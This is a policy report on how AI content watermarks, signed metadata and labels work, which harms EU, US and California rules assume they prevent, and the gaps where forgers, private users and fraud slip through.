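# What harms AI content labels, watermarks and provenance rules are meant to prevent, and what they miss

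## How marks and labels work, and what a threat model is

AI content labelling means indicating to people or software that a picture, recording or text came from a generative AI system. Developers build hidden signals into their models' output, social media platforms attach notices to posts, and a growing number of governments require one or the other. The EU's AI Act, for instance, requires companies whose systems generate images, audio, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable form. Supporters hope such rules will curb deception, fraud and other harms. Whether a mark can do that depends on how it works and how the harm happens.

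*AI Watermarking* (Fábrega, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) examined 49 bills, laws and policy documents from the United States and the EU and found "watermarking" used in several incompatible senses. Sometimes the word means an invisible signal inside an image, sometimes it also includes information attached to the file, and sometimes it covers every method of tracing where content came from. By contrast, nearly everyone uses "provenance" to mean information about a piece of content's origin and later changes. In this report, a mark is a sign of origin that software can read, and a label is a notice that a person can see or hear.

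### One image, from prompt to feed

Suppose someone asks ChatGPT for a realistic picture of a flooded high street. The file will carry two marks, signed metadata and a watermark, which OpenAI adds to images from ChatGPT.

Metadata is information stored in the file alongside the picture, such as the date or the author's name. Anyone can edit ordinary metadata. Signed metadata uses cryptography to make edits detectable. Its best-known standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, and apps display the records as Content Credentials. C2PA (2025) describes a record with three parts. Assertions are statements about the file, for example that a particular tool created it. A claim connects those statements to a signer. A digital signature, which the signer computes with a secret key, makes later changes to the record detectable. One of the assertions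 must be a "hard binding", typically a hash, which is a short code computed from the file's bytes that changes if the bytes change.

To check the flood picture, a program recomputes the hash, tests the signature and checks whether the signer's certificate traces back to a list of trusted authorities. The check fails if someone has retouched the picture or changed its recorded history, though an editing program that supports the standard can add a new record for the edited version. If someone has deleted the record, the program has nothing to check.

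OpenAI uses SynthID, a Google DeepMind system that watermarks an image by slightly altering its pixels in a pattern that people don't notice but a matching detector can find. Susser, Thickstun and Vidan (2026), in *From Forensics to Ecosystems*, point out that an AI watermark should still be detectable after a fair amount of alteration, whereas a signature should become invalid when someone alters the document.

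The price of that toughness is an answer in probabilities, and whoever runs the detector has to decide how much evidence is enough. Take a watermark that carries a 32-bit key. From an unmarked picture the decoder still reads out 32 bits, in effect coin tosses, and the chance that at least 30 of them happen to match the key is

$$\frac{1 + 32 + 496}{2^{32}} \approx 1.2 \times 10^{-7}$$

where the three terms count the ways of getting no bit, one bit or two bits wrong. That is about one in eight million. Accept 29 matches and the chance rises tenfold, to 1.3 in a million. Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni (2026), in *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance*, capped this risk at one in a million when they tested watermarks against an expected key, so by their rule 30 matches would pass and 29 would not. A laxer rule finds more damaged watermarks and also more watermarks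 that were never there.

Text has no pixels to hide a mark in, and it loses its metadata when someone copies and pastes it, so a text watermark has to be in the choice of words. In the version that OpenAI runs for ChatGPT users in the EU, a secret key biases the model's random choices between plausible next words. A detector with the same key checks whether a passage follows the resulting pattern more often than expected by chance.

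Now the user takes a screenshot of the flood picture, trims the edges and posts the result. The screenshot is a new file without Content Credentials, but the watermark has probably survived unless the cropping was heavy. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) says the company uses both marks because metadata can hold more detail and a watermark withstands more handling. An image can also have intact metadata but no detectable watermark, as in a sample check in OpenAI's developer guide, where the signed metadata includes the model's name and the time of creation to the second.

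A fingerprint can recover a picture's lost record without changing the picture. Someone computes a compact description of the picture and stores it in a registry with the record. One older method, pHash, keeps only the coarse patterns of light and dark in an image and notes whether each is stronger or weaker than the median. A resized or recompressed copy gives nearly the same string of bits, so a platform that has only the copy can search the registry for the closest entry. The search can match the wrong picture, and this becomes more likely as the registry grows. At one false match per ten million comparisons, a search through ten million pictures produces one wrong match on average. Kazempourradi and colleagues want that rate or a lower one for any service with millions of files, because a false match attaches the wrong history to a picture.

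These methods all require someone to have marked or registered the image beforehand, but a forensic detector does not. It is typically a classifier, a program that has learned from examples to tell synthetic content from real, using the traces that generation leaves behind. It can therefore catch the output of tools whose makers never marked anything. But developers train generators to produce output that nobody can tell from human work. The builders of detectors and generators therefore work against each other, as Susser and colleagues note, whereas they collaborate on watermarks. Fábrega and colleagues describe classifiers as prone to false alarms and easy to evade, and OpenAI released one and later withdrew it.

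Once the flood picture reaches a platform, the platform must decide whether to label it. Instagram relies on creators' disclosures and on signals in the files they upload (Sunnetci, 2026, *Instagram to stop recommending realistic AI-generated posts without labels*). TikTok uses those sources as well as its own detection models. In *More ways to spot, shape and understand AI-generated content* (2025), TikTok also announced a watermark that only it can read. It planned to add this watermark to uploads that arrive with Content Credentials, so that a later edit or re-upload would not lose the information. Who can read a watermark depends on who has the keys or access to a detector. Google, unlike TikTok, lets the public use a detector for its watermark, SynthID, and in October 2026 it fully released the detector for images and videos worldwide (Romero, 2026, *Google's SynthID AI content detector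 expands globally*).

Since December 2026, Instagram has also stopped recommending a post if it detects a realistic AI image without a label, until the creator adds one or wins an appeal. Hutchinson (2026), in *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling*, quotes the company as conceding that its systems "may not always get this right". If the system works, a follower who scrolls past the image of the flooded street sees a small notice that AI made it.

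### Five questions about a defence

Security engineers call a statement of what a defence is up against a threat model. It answers five questions, and for the flood picture a labelling rule seems to imply roughly these answers:

- What is protected? The viewer's belief about whether a camera or a model produced the picture.
- Who attacks? A person who posts it as a photograph.
- With what abilities? Those of an ordinary user of a mainstream tool, who doesn't know how to remove the marks or doesn't bother.
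- By what route does harm occur? Viewers take the picture for a record of a real flood and act on it, say by giving money to a bogus appeal.
- Which step does the defence interrupt? The moment at which a viewer takes the picture for a photograph.

Small changes in these answers can make the same defence useless. For example, the poster might run a model on a private computer. NIST's *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024), an overview by the US standards institute, explains that most watermarking is done by separate software around the model, so anyone with the source code can switch it off without retraining the model. The picture then has no mark for a platform to detect. Calling a watermark "robust" also requires a threat model, because a mark may survive some kinds of treatment and not others. Kazempourradi and colleagues say that their watermark tests, which include resizing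 and compression, measure whether a mark survives ordinary distribution. Those tests don't show whether it would survive a deliberate attempt to remove it.

Laws and platform rules rarely spell out all five answers, so readers have to infer the missing ones from scope and exemptions. This is fairly easy with Instagram's rule, which covers images, video and audio that people could reasonably mistake for authentic recordings, and exempts cartoons, other clearly stylised work and minor AI edits. That scope makes sense only if the harm comes from people believing that AI content is real.

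### The chain from mark to behaviour

For a machine-readable mark to prevent harm, seven things have to happen in order:

1. The tool marks its output.
2. The mark survives editing and sharing.
3. A platform reads it.
4. The platform shows a label.
5. The viewer notices the label.
6. The viewer's belief about the content changes.
7. The viewer behaves differently as a result.

If each link held nine times in ten, given that the earlier ones had held, the whole chain would hold $0.9^7 \approx 0.48$ of the time, slightly less than half. Some links are probably much weaker than that. Noticing is an obvious candidate, because a platform can easily count the labels it displays but can't directly observe what people take in. Meta's *Labeling AI Content* reports that Instagram displayed its label more than a trillion times over 29 days in October 2024, and that users clicked on it or took some other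 action about 60 million times, or around six actions per 100,000 displays. Neither the number of displays nor the rate of actions measures attention, because people can miss a label that is displayed, and plenty surely notice one without clicking it.

A success rate averaged over all AI content also overstates how well the chain works against deception. Hobbyists have no reason to strip a watermark, while a forger needs to break only the easiest link. A rule could therefore work for most synthetic images on a platform but for hardly any of those that people post to deceive. Self-disclosure makes labelling far simpler for people who are willing to be honest, because the first three links aren't needed when a creator ticks the box marked "AI".

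When the chain breaks, an AI image reaches the viewer without a label, just as a real photograph would. If OpenAI's public checking tool finds no mark, the result is inconclusive, because the image may have lost its marks along the way or come from another company's model, which the tool does not cover. A missing label is no better as evidence, but a viewer may still draw a conclusion from it.

### Origin, truth and harm

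If every link holds, the viewer learns that AI made the picture. Whether the picture is true and whether it does any harm are separate questions, though public debate often treats all three as one.

In May 2023 a Facebook user posted a clip of President Biden exchanging "I Voted" stickers with his granddaughter. Somebody had edited real footage, looping one moment so that it suggested inappropriate behaviour. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, agreed that the post did not break the company's rule on manipulated media, because the editor had not used AI. The clip would have passed a check for AI even though it was misleading. People also often use AI to make things that are not misleading, such as an accurate diagram or a sharper version of a genuine photograph.

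Even the question of whether AI made something can lack a yes-or-no answer. Meta's "Made with AI" label, introduced in May 2024, appeared on images with only minor AI edits, which surprised the people who had made them. Meta changed the wording to "AI info", according to Partnership on AI's *How Meta updated its approach to direct disclosure based on user feedback*, a case study that Meta submitted to the non-profit. The marks that labels rely on have the same limit. OpenAI warns that a detected signal shows that one of its tools processed a file, but not how much of the content the tool generated.

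The designers of these systems mostly don't claim to verify truth. C2PA states that its credentials carry no judgement on whether the recorded history is true. They show only that the record is well formed, that nobody has tampered with it and that a trusted party signed it. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), which is critical of the standard, also distinguishes provenance, the history of a file, from authenticity, which includes whether the content truthfully represents events. If a camera signed a photograph of a real flood and somebody posted it five years later as a picture of that morning, the photograph would still pass every cryptographic check.

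A mark also doesn't show whether content is harmful. A false picture may be a harmless joke, while sharing a real intimate photograph without its subject's consent can do harm. NIST notes that authentic content can be harmful or misleading. It lists the audience, the context and the sophistication of whoever is behind the content among the factors that determine the risk, and a mark records none of these.

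A rule can fail because a link breaks, but it can also miss a harm when every link holds, if the harm never depended on a mistake about origin. The clearest test is openly synthetic content, which its audience knows is AI-made from a label or from how it looks. Instagram's new rule leaves alone the AI-animated dramas about cruel fruit described in *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). That is reasonable if deception is the only worry, but a sexual image of a real woman can humiliate her even with "AI" printed across it.

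People can also dismiss real media as fake. A politician filmed taking a bribe can claim that AI made the video, and the absence of an AI mark is weak evidence against this because forgers remove marks. The advantage that liars gain this way is called the liar's dividend.

The volume of AI-generated content is another problem. Susser and colleagues observe that AI-generated songs on a music streaming service threaten to draw some of listeners' attention away from human artists, and that labeling each song correctly does not restore it. They suggest using watermarks to measure how much synthetic material a platform holds, much as epidemiologists test wastewater to track a disease through a town. Even a watermark that detectors often miss may be good enough for this purpose.

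## What the European rules say they prevent, and whom they exempt

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers marks and labels. Lawmakers gave their reasons for it in recitals 132 to 136, part of the Act's preamble. In July 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive body, published its reading of Article 50 as *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems*. The Guidelines summarize the lawmakers' reasons as reducing impersonation, deception, misinformation, manipulation at scale and fraud, and limiting damage to democratic processes and to trust in society. They are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the authorities that enforce the Act will probably use them as a starting point.

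The Commission says marks on AI content help prevent harm because people who know that content came from AI can make informed decisions. *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues), a voluntary rulebook that independent experts drafted for companies under Article 50, adds that a label is meant to tell people that content is artificial, not whether it is trustworthy. On this account, the rules can work against fraud or misinformation only where the harm depends on a mistake about origin, and only if someone who learns the origin then acts differently.

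Neither document describes an assumed attacker, so the best evidence of one is whom the duties bind and whom they leave out.

### Marks from providers, labels from deployers

Article 50(2) binds providers, meaning companies and other bodies that develop an AI system, or have one developed, and supply it under their own name, whether or not they charge for it and wherever they are based. They must ensure that the system's images, audio, video and text carry a machine-readable mark, and that people have a way to detect it. Under the Code, most media need both signed metadata and a watermark, while plain text needs only a watermark.

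Article 50(4) binds deployers, meaning people and organisations that use an AI system under their own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. They must tell the audience that AI made or altered a deepfake, or a text that informs the public on a matter of public interest. They can't rely on the provider's hidden mark for this, because people must be able to notice the label without any tool or special effort. (Article 50 also requires chatbots to disclose that they are chatbots, and deployers to tell people when a system reads their emotions or sorts them by their biometric data.)

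The mark mainly helps a viewer who is already suspicious, unlike the label, which is meant for one who suspects nothing. The Act requires that people be informed no later than their first exposure. For marks, the European Commission takes this to mean the moment when somebody opens a detector to verify an item. A person who sees the AI picture of a flooded high street and gives money to a bogus appeal without suspecting anything never opens a detector. Somebody else, in practice a platform, would have to check the picture for her.

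Marks also do little to deter forgers. The Commission explains that a mark shows how content was made, not who made it, and that providers should not process information about the creator for this purpose. If a forger leaves the mark in place, it can therefore reveal that the picture is AI-made but not identify the forger.

The exceptions to the marking duty fit this focus on the viewer. Providers need not mark standard editing or changes that leave the meaning intact. The Commission's examples include removing red-eye, reducing noise, blurring faces and colourising black-and-white pictures. Providers must mark an image if they replace a face, alter someone's body shape or skin colour, or remove a person in a way that changes what the scene means. AI translations are exempt, but AI summaries are not. Traffic between machines that no person sees falls outside the duty altogether, as does source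 code. AI-written malware can do harm, but not by misleading a reader about where the code came from.

### When a picture counts as a deepfake

Article 3(60) defines a deepfake as an image, sound recording or video that AI has made or altered, that resembles "existing persons, objects, places, entities or events", and that gives someone the false impression that it is authentic or truthful. The European Commission breaks this definition into four conditions, all of which must hold.

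The content must closely resemble its subject but need not be identical to it. The subject must also be on the list, which is broad. "Entities" means animals and other living things, and "events" covers almost any realistic scene. The flood picture easily meets both conditions.

The subject must also be "existing", which the Commission interprets broadly. A picture of an invented high street still qualifies if the place could plausibly exist or have existed, and so does a picture of a realistic person whom the model invented. The Commission rightly says that plausible inventions can be a major source of deception, but "existing" is an odd word for them, and a court might not accept this interpretation.

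The rules exclude content that breaks the laws of nature and has no potential to mislead. The Commission's examples include a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower and mice arguing about cheese in an advertisement. This assumes that people may misjudge a plausible scene but will recognise an impossible one. That seems a sensible place to draw the line for deception, but the test doesn't cover the humiliation that an absurd picture can cause a real person who appears in it.

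The last condition is met if content falsely appears to be either authentic or truthful. Content is authentic if it is what it purports to be in its source or making, and truthful if it gets the facts right. Even an accurate video can therefore be a deepfake. One of the Commission's examples is a realistic avatar of a chief executive congratulating employees on the past year's results. The results may be real and the executive may have approved every word, but the executive never stood in front of the camera. The duty to label is therefore meant to prevent false beliefs about the origin of content, even when they lead to no other false beliefs.

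The rule applies regardless of intent, so a charity that illustrates a genuine flood appeal with a realistic AI picture has the same duty as a company that sets out to mislead. The rule is therefore easier to enforce, because authorities don't have to prove intent, and it covers careless organisations as well as dishonest ones.

Whether content counts as a deepfake depends partly on its audience and context. A deployer can't use the average viewer as the standard. If children or elderly people will foreseeably see the content, their likely confusion may be enough to make it a deepfake. Film audiences expect artifice, so an AI-generated prairie behind real actors is not a deepfake, though a wholly AI-generated actor probably is. Small edits usually don't make something a deepfake, but background changes that would be harmless in an advertisement may mislead in a news photograph.

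Deployers don't have to consider how third parties might spread the content beyond the audience the deployers could foresee. That is fair to deployers, but a clip made for subscribers who understand what they are watching can still mislead strangers who see it a day later.

### Who need not label

Private individuals are surely the largest group without a duty to label. The Act exempts people who use AI in a purely personal, non-professional activity, such as making a Christmas card with fake pictures of relatives. The European Commission's examples of exempt use also include making deepfakes in a personal capacity and spreading them on social media.

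Two months earlier, the Commission had taken nearly the opposite view. Under its May consultation draft (European Commission, 2026), a resident who made and publicly shared a deepfake of the town's mayor to criticise local policy had to label it. The Commission reasoned that content which may affect public debate is not purely personal. The draft also denied the exemption to criminal activities, even those that bring in no money. Neither passage is in the July text.

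There are decent arguments for the change. A fine of up to €15 million is a heavy threat to someone who mocks a mayor, and no authority could police every account. But the change has a considerable drawback. The official list of harms includes damage to democratic processes, yet an ordinary voter with a free image generator can now post a convincing fake of a candidate without any duty under Article 50 to say it is fake. A court could still restore the draft's reading by deciding that a public political post isn't "purely personal".

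After this exemption, the labelling duty applies to organisations and people acting professionally. The Commission counts as professional any activity from which a person regularly gains an economic benefit, which includes an influencer with regular earnings and, it seems, a full-time fraudster, though fraudsters will ignore the duty. Foreign propaganda offices are also covered, because deployers outside the EU must label deepfakes that they knowingly direct at Europeans, including by posting them on the open internet. But the EU can do little to enforce the duty against an office that doesn't identify itself. Identifiable people with a reputation to lose are the most likely to comply, and few of them intend to commit fraud.

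Providers must mark their tools' output even when the user is exempt, so the family's Christmas card and the deepfake of the mayor must both carry a mark. Article 50 therefore relies on businesses to disclose the AI content they publish, but for everyone else it relies on the mark alone, which the user didn't choose and may not know about. Relying on the mark makes sense against casual deceivers, who take whatever a mainstream tool gives them. The Commission also expects marks to withstand deliberate attacks as well as ordinary editing, as far as is technically feasible. How well they can do so is a question for security testing.

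**Platforms** that only host or pass on other people's content have no duty under Article 50. The Commission strongly encourages them to preserve marks and help users detect AI content, but it can't use the AI Act to make them. The Act makes the first of the seven links between a mark and a change in behaviour compulsory and sets requirements for the second. The third and fourth links, reading the mark and showing a label, are voluntary under the Act whenever the person who posts is exempt.

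Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, covers part of this gap. It requires very large platforms and search engines to assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks to elections, and lists prominent marking of deceptive fakes as one measure they may take. That measure extends to fakes made without AI, so a platform could mark the looped clip of President Biden even though the clip would fall outside Article 50. Smaller platforms have no duty to reduce systemic risks.

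Article 50 applies to the provider of a complete open-source AI system, as it does to any other provider, but not to someone who publishes only a component. The Commission counts a model as a component if it is not a system by itself, and only encourages publishers of such models to build in marks.

Suppose a resident downloads such a model, runs it at home and posts a deepfake of the mayor. Article 50 does not require the model's publisher to add a mark or the resident to label the deepfake, and nothing in the Act requires the platform to check. A court might treat the resident as a provider, with duties under Article 50, for having put the system together. The resident needs more skill than the user of a mainstream chatbot, but nowhere near the resources of a state.

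### Satire, art and edited text

When a work is evidently satire, art or fiction to its audience, a deployer must still disclose any deepfake in it, but may do so in a way that doesn't spoil the work. Bontcheva and colleagues allow the label to appear beside a video or in the credits, and for an exhibition or cinema they accept a notice in the leaflet or on the entrance ticket. According to the European Commission, a doctored picture of a politician in a scene that clearly mocks a policy qualifies for this lighter duty, but pictures of celebrities doing things that never happened, with no satirical or fictional purpose, do not. If a work is both creative and informative, the standard duty applies.

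Allowing a discreet notice on satire assumes that an audience which gets the joke is already largely safe from deception. That holds for the first audience, but someone can cut thirty seconds out of a satirical film and post them without the notice in the credits. The clip may then carry only the provider's mark. The ordinary rules for video address this problem by requiring signatories of the Code to show the label at the start and, where possible, at regular intervals, partly because people take screenshots and clips.

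Impersonation harms both the audience that believes the fake and the person whose face or voice it uses. Article 50 protects the audience but gives the person depicted no say, so they have to rely on other laws. Recital 134 makes the lighter treatment subject to safeguards for the rights of third parties, and the Commission points to data protection, intellectual property and personality rights. The Commission also states that labelling illegal content, such as child sexual abuse material or intimate images made without consent, does not make it legal.

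A deployer must label AI text only if it is published, aims to inform the public and concerns a matter of public interest. The Commission takes such matters to include politics, health, the environment and anything else that merits public debate. Even then, the text needs no label if either a person has reviewed it or an editor has exercised control over it, and somebody holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. For example, an AI-generated article about EU policy needs a label on an unsupervised website, but not in a newspaper if an editor has checked the substance and the publisher takes editorial responsibility.

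For text, lawmakers therefore seem to worry less about AI authorship than about publication without anyone who has checked the facts and can be held responsible. They assume that a responsible editor protects readers about as well as a label would. The exemption for edited text does not extend to deepfakes, so a newspaper must label a realistic AI-generated video even if its editor has approved it. The difference is defensible because readers expect newspaper articles to be edited but tend to treat a video as a recording of real events.

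For the exception to apply, the Commission requires a review that includes at least a fact-check by somebody with relevant knowledge. Spell-checking or a cursory sign-off is not enough. An outlet that knowingly publishes falsehoods should fail that test. But the Code doesn't require publishers to document the review of individual texts, so an authority that suspects a propaganda site of inventing its editorial process would need other evidence.

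The limits on text matter most for fraud, one of the harms that lawmakers named. In one of its simplest forms, a swindler asks a chatbot for a message from a "bank" and pastes it into an email to one customer. Article 50 requires no visible label on the email, because it is private correspondence rather than published text. The duty to disclose chatbots doesn't apply either, because the customer never dealt with the system directly. The provider must still watermark the text unless it is very short, but a message of a few lines may well be too short, and few recipients would think of running an email through a detector. If the swindler lets an AI agent conduct the conversation, the agent's provider must have designed it to disclose that it is an AI. A fake voice message would count as a deepfake, but the duty to label it would fall on the swindler.

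The rules exempt police and some other authorities where the law authorises them to use AI to detect, prevent, investigate or prosecute crime. Lawmakers accept deception by AI as legitimate in these cases, for instance when an AI acts as an undercover agent.

### Large quantities, one item at a time

Bontcheva and colleagues begin their recitals by saying that AI systems can generate and manipulate "large quantities of synthetic content", and that people find it increasingly hard to tell that content from human work. They connect both developments to declining trust and to manipulation at scale. The duties that follow address the difficulty of telling synthetic content from human work. The provider must mark each output, and the deployer must label each deepfake or relevant text. The European Commission confirms that the duty to inform applies to every output and every person exposed to it.

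Article 50's requirements don't depend on how many items someone publishes. A website that publishes ten thousand properly labelled AI-written articles on public affairs complies as fully as one that publishes ten. AI-generated fantasy novels need no visible label because they don't inform the public about anything, so a seller could fill an online bookshop with them. Even if everyone complies, readers may be unable to find what they are looking for, and human writers may lose their audience.

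The rules may nonetheless affect quantity indirectly. The exception for edited text requires human review, which adds staff costs to publishing unlabelled articles in bulk. Even at ten minutes per article, a site that posted 1,000 a day would need about 167 hours of review daily, or about 21 people working eight-hour shifts. The site can avoid that expense by labelling its articles, in which case the effect on quantity depends on whether labels deter readers.

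Marks could also help platforms count synthetic material or rank it lower. The Commission expects very large platforms to use marks when they assess systemic risks under the Digital Services Act. This is probably the closest the European rules come to dealing with the volume of synthetic content, but the platforms and the authorities that supervise them decide what to do with the count.

### Dates, fines and signatories

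Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. An amending law known as the AI Omnibus gave providers until 2 December 2026 to mark the output of systems already on the market before August. The extension covered only marking and detection, so deployers have had to label deepfakes since August, however old the tool. Deepfakes made before that month don't have to be labelled retroactively. But an AI-written article from July needs a label if its author publishes it in September without human review.

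Companies that break the rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined €300 million. For small and medium-sized businesses, the limit is the lower of the two figures, which is €60,000 for a business with a turnover of €2 million. National market surveillance authorities do most of the enforcing. The AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises systems whose provider also built the underlying general-purpose model, so it oversees marking by companies such as OpenAI and Google. Anyone who thinks a company has broken the rules can complain to the authorities.

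The Code, published on 10 June 2026, is voluntary, but companies have good reason to sign. The Commission and the AI Board, where the member states are represented, have assessed it as adequate. Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act — Commission Confirms Transparency Code of Practice as Adequate* (2026), a law firm's note, reported the decision on 30 July, three days before the duties took effect. Signing is not conclusive proof of compliance, but authorities will mainly check whether signatories do what the Code requires, and may take their commitments into account when setting a fine. Companies that don't sign must show by other means that they comply, for example through a point-by-point comparison with the Code, and can expect more questions.

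By 18 November 2026, 266 organisations had signed, according to the European Commission (2026). Of these, 103 had signed the section for providers and 219 the section for deployers, so 56 had signed both. The providers include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Black Forest Labs, which makes image models. Neither xAI, the developer of Grok, nor the image generator Midjourney is on the list. They may comply in other ways, so their absence doesn't show that their output lacks marks.

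The deployers include Lufthansa, Bulgari, the National Bank of Romania, the European Court of Auditors, several Greek and Lithuanian news sites, and fourteen offices of the advertising agencies McCann and Universal Media, most of them in the western Balkans. These organisations might mislead customers or readers through carelessness or advertisements that make a product look better than it is, but few of them seem likely to commit fraud, such as cloning a grandson's voice to ask for bail money.

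There is little enforcement to assess so far. The Commission reported no fine or investigation under Article 50 on its page for the Guidelines, last updated on 5 November, or on its page for the Code. Labelling had been compulsory for only about three months by then, and providers of older systems had until December to start marking their output.

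## What American and Asian labelling rules assume

In the United States most labelling law comes from the states, and much of it began with fear of fake election adverts. The survey by Fábrega and colleagues, which ran from January 2022 to early January 2025, included 43 bills and laws, of which 32 came from 18 states, ten from Congress, and one, the AI Act, from the EU. Only seven became law: two in California, one each in Colorado, Florida, Utah and Wisconsin, and the AI Act. All ten federal bills failed. Most of the failed bills lapsed automatically when a legislative session ended, which is poor evidence that legislators opposed labelling.

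### Three kinds of bill

The most common kind, with 26 examples, requires people who use AI in a particular setting to say so. Most of these, 17 bills, concern elections and political advertising. A North Carolina bill, for instance, would have required a statement on any political advert made "in whole or in part" with generative AI. Such a bill assumes that a campaign or supporter will show voters a fake of a candidate, and that the authorities can identify and punish whoever did it. The advertiser adds the label, so the rule doesn't depend on a watermark, detector or platform. It does little about people who post fakes anonymously, because they have no reason to disclose that they used AI.

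Fourteen documents instead require the companies that provide AI models to mark everything the models produce, whatever the setting. This makes sense if anyone might misuse any output and nobody can count on the person who posts it to be honest. Like the EU's marking duty, it relies on deceivers leaving the mark in place.

Ten documents, including Florida's law, order government agencies to develop standards. They assume the obstacle is the lack of an agreed method, and they leave whoever writes the standard to decide which attackers it should guard against. Six documents combine approaches, and only the EU's Act uses all three.

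The bills also differ in how much AI use they require before they apply. Seventeen cover any use, which read literally includes a spelling checker or a phone that brightens photographs automatically. Eight cover only "substantial" changes, and three give no definition. Of the other fifteen, five cover content where AI changed the meaning a reasonable person would take from it, and ten cover content that looks real when it isn't. Fábrega and colleagues observe that this test of realism leaves out obviously fake pornography. The EU's definition of a deepfake has the same gap.

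### What the bills say about attackers

Robustness is the only technical property of a mark mentioned in any of the 43 documents. Ten mention it, and six of those call for as much of it as is technically feasible. That doesn't tell an engineer what to build. The most robust visible mark would cover the whole picture, and the wording leaves open which kinds of change a mark has to survive.

A decent defence of this vagueness is that statutes often leave the numbers to others, as Nemecek, Jiang and Ayday (2025) point out in *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance*. The US Clean Air Act, for example, directs the Environmental Protection Agency to set pollutant levels. But nobody has yet written the standard that would supply the numbers for watermarks, so a regulator can't say whether a given mark is robust enough.

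The bills assume that an attacker wants to remove a mark, and none of them addresses forgery. Someone who collects enough marked content can learn to put the same mark on a picture of their choice, and could then blame a company for an offensive image that its model never made.

Fourteen bills call for a hidden disclosure, but only two, both Californian, mention that someone has to detect it. Under the other twelve, a watermark that nobody could read might comply. No document discusses who should run the detectors, although a company that holds a watermark's secret key could give false answers.

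Seven bills prohibited anyone from removing a disclosure. People can destroy a mark without meaning to deceive anyone, for example by translating a text, tidying its spacing or compressing an image. Only Ohio's bill required an intent to conceal that AI made the content. The other six treated all removal as deceptive, so ordinary users could have broken the law, as could researchers who test watermarks by trying to remove them.

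Enforcement is a more basic problem, because an authority cannot prove that an unlabelled advert broke the law without showing that AI made it. Lawmakers proposed the bills because this is hard to show. Twenty-two of the documents mention no penalty.

Fábrega and colleagues also complain that lawmakers rarely explain how knowing the origin of content would reduce the harms that concern them. People committed fraud and spread political lies long before generative AI. A 2024 election briefing from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, one of the six non-legislative documents in the survey, is more practical. To counter AI-written phishing emails, it recommends measures such as multi-factor authentication, which works whether or not the recipient recognises the email as synthetic.

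The federal government followed the standards approach for a while. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 asked agencies to identify methods for authenticating, labelling and detecting synthetic content, which led to the NIST overview. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. According to Nemecek and colleagues, his administration's AI Action Plan still asks NIST to turn a deepfake evaluation programme into a guideline and a voluntary benchmark, but these concern forensic detection and don't require anyone to mark content.

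### California's three-step plan

California has the most ambitious American scheme. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's staff analysis, *California AI Transparency Act* (2024), sets out the idea in "three easy steps": label everything AI makes as "fake", label everything cameras record as "real", and make platforms show the labels. The state has since legislated for all three. SB 942, passed in 2024, covers AI companies. AB 853, passed in 2025, added platforms, cameras and sites that host AI models. SB 1000, which took effect on 30 September 2026, rewrote much of the first step only weeks after that step had come into force.

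Under the text of SB 1000 published by CalMatters (2026), anyone who produces a generative AI system that the public can use in California must put a hidden disclosure in its images, video and audio, as far as technically feasible. The disclosure must give the provider's name, the system and its version, the time, a unique identifier, and whether the system created the content or altered it. The provider must also offer a free tool that reads the disclosure. The earlier version applied only to systems with more than a million monthly users. Users have no duty to disclose anything.

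The legislature's findings name misinformation about public health, threats to elections, fraud and extortion. The duties don't cover text, so a phishing email needs no mark even though the findings name fraud. Text was left out because in 2024 the committee thought marking it was not yet feasible at scale.

The law is really designed for public posts, and other examples in the committee's analyses also fit it badly. In one, fraudsters in Hong Kong took $25.6 million from a company after an employee joined a video call in which every other participant was a deepfake. In another, between 5,000 and 20,000 New Hampshire residents received phone calls in which a clone of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in a primary. A voice-cloning company covered by California's law would have to mark its audio, but someone would still have to check for the mark. The law's definition of a large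 platform covers social media, file sharing, search engines and messaging services that can reach more than 100 people at once. It excludes telecommunications services and doesn't mention video calls.

California goes further than the EU for posts on large platforms. From January 2027, AB 853 requires platforms with more than two million monthly users to detect provenance data that follows widely adopted standards, according to the copy of the act in Sidley's *California AI Transparency Act*. The EU's AI Act leaves this detection voluntary. The version of AB 853 described in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *California AI Transparency Act* (2025) also required a conspicuous label and forbade platforms to strip the data. At first, an AI company could have complied by using a private watermark that no platform had to read. SB 1000 prevents this by requiring marks to work with recognised industry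 standards.

SB 1000 also deleted a duty to offer users a visible label. The bill's author, Senator Becker, argued that visible labels imply that "unlabeled content is authentic and labeled content is suspect", whether or not that is true. Researchers call the first half of this the implied authenticity effect, in which people trust unlabelled items more because other items carry labels. The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, a campaign group, objected that a visible label is still the quickest way for consumers to learn where content came from. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California AI Transparency Act* (2026) records both views. If Becker's argument is right, it seems to extend further than he wanted and apply equally to the labels that platforms will show, because plenty of AI content will reach them without a readable mark.

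The camera duty, which starts in 2028, is the most unusual part of the scheme. Makers of new cameras, phones and voice recorders must let users attach a hidden record of the device and the time. Most labelling laws address only fakes that people believe. The Senate committee's analysis also mentions the liar's dividend, the advantage liars gain when they can dismiss real recordings as fake. A signed recording would give an honest witness something to show a sceptic. But phones sold before 2028 will stay in use for years, so the lack of a hidden record won't be evidence that a recording is fake. The Consumer Technology Association, an industry group, opposed AB 853, arguing that it legislated before the tools for compliance were widely available.

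The committees knew about some of the attacks. Both Assembly analyses describe using an AI system "like a copy machine", where someone feeds in a real photograph and gets it back nearly unchanged but marked as AI. SB 1000 reduces the problem a little by not requiring providers to mark an image after a minor change, such as cropping or brightening, and by requiring the mark to distinguish altered content from created content. But anyone who wants to discredit a real photograph can still ask for a slightly bigger alteration.

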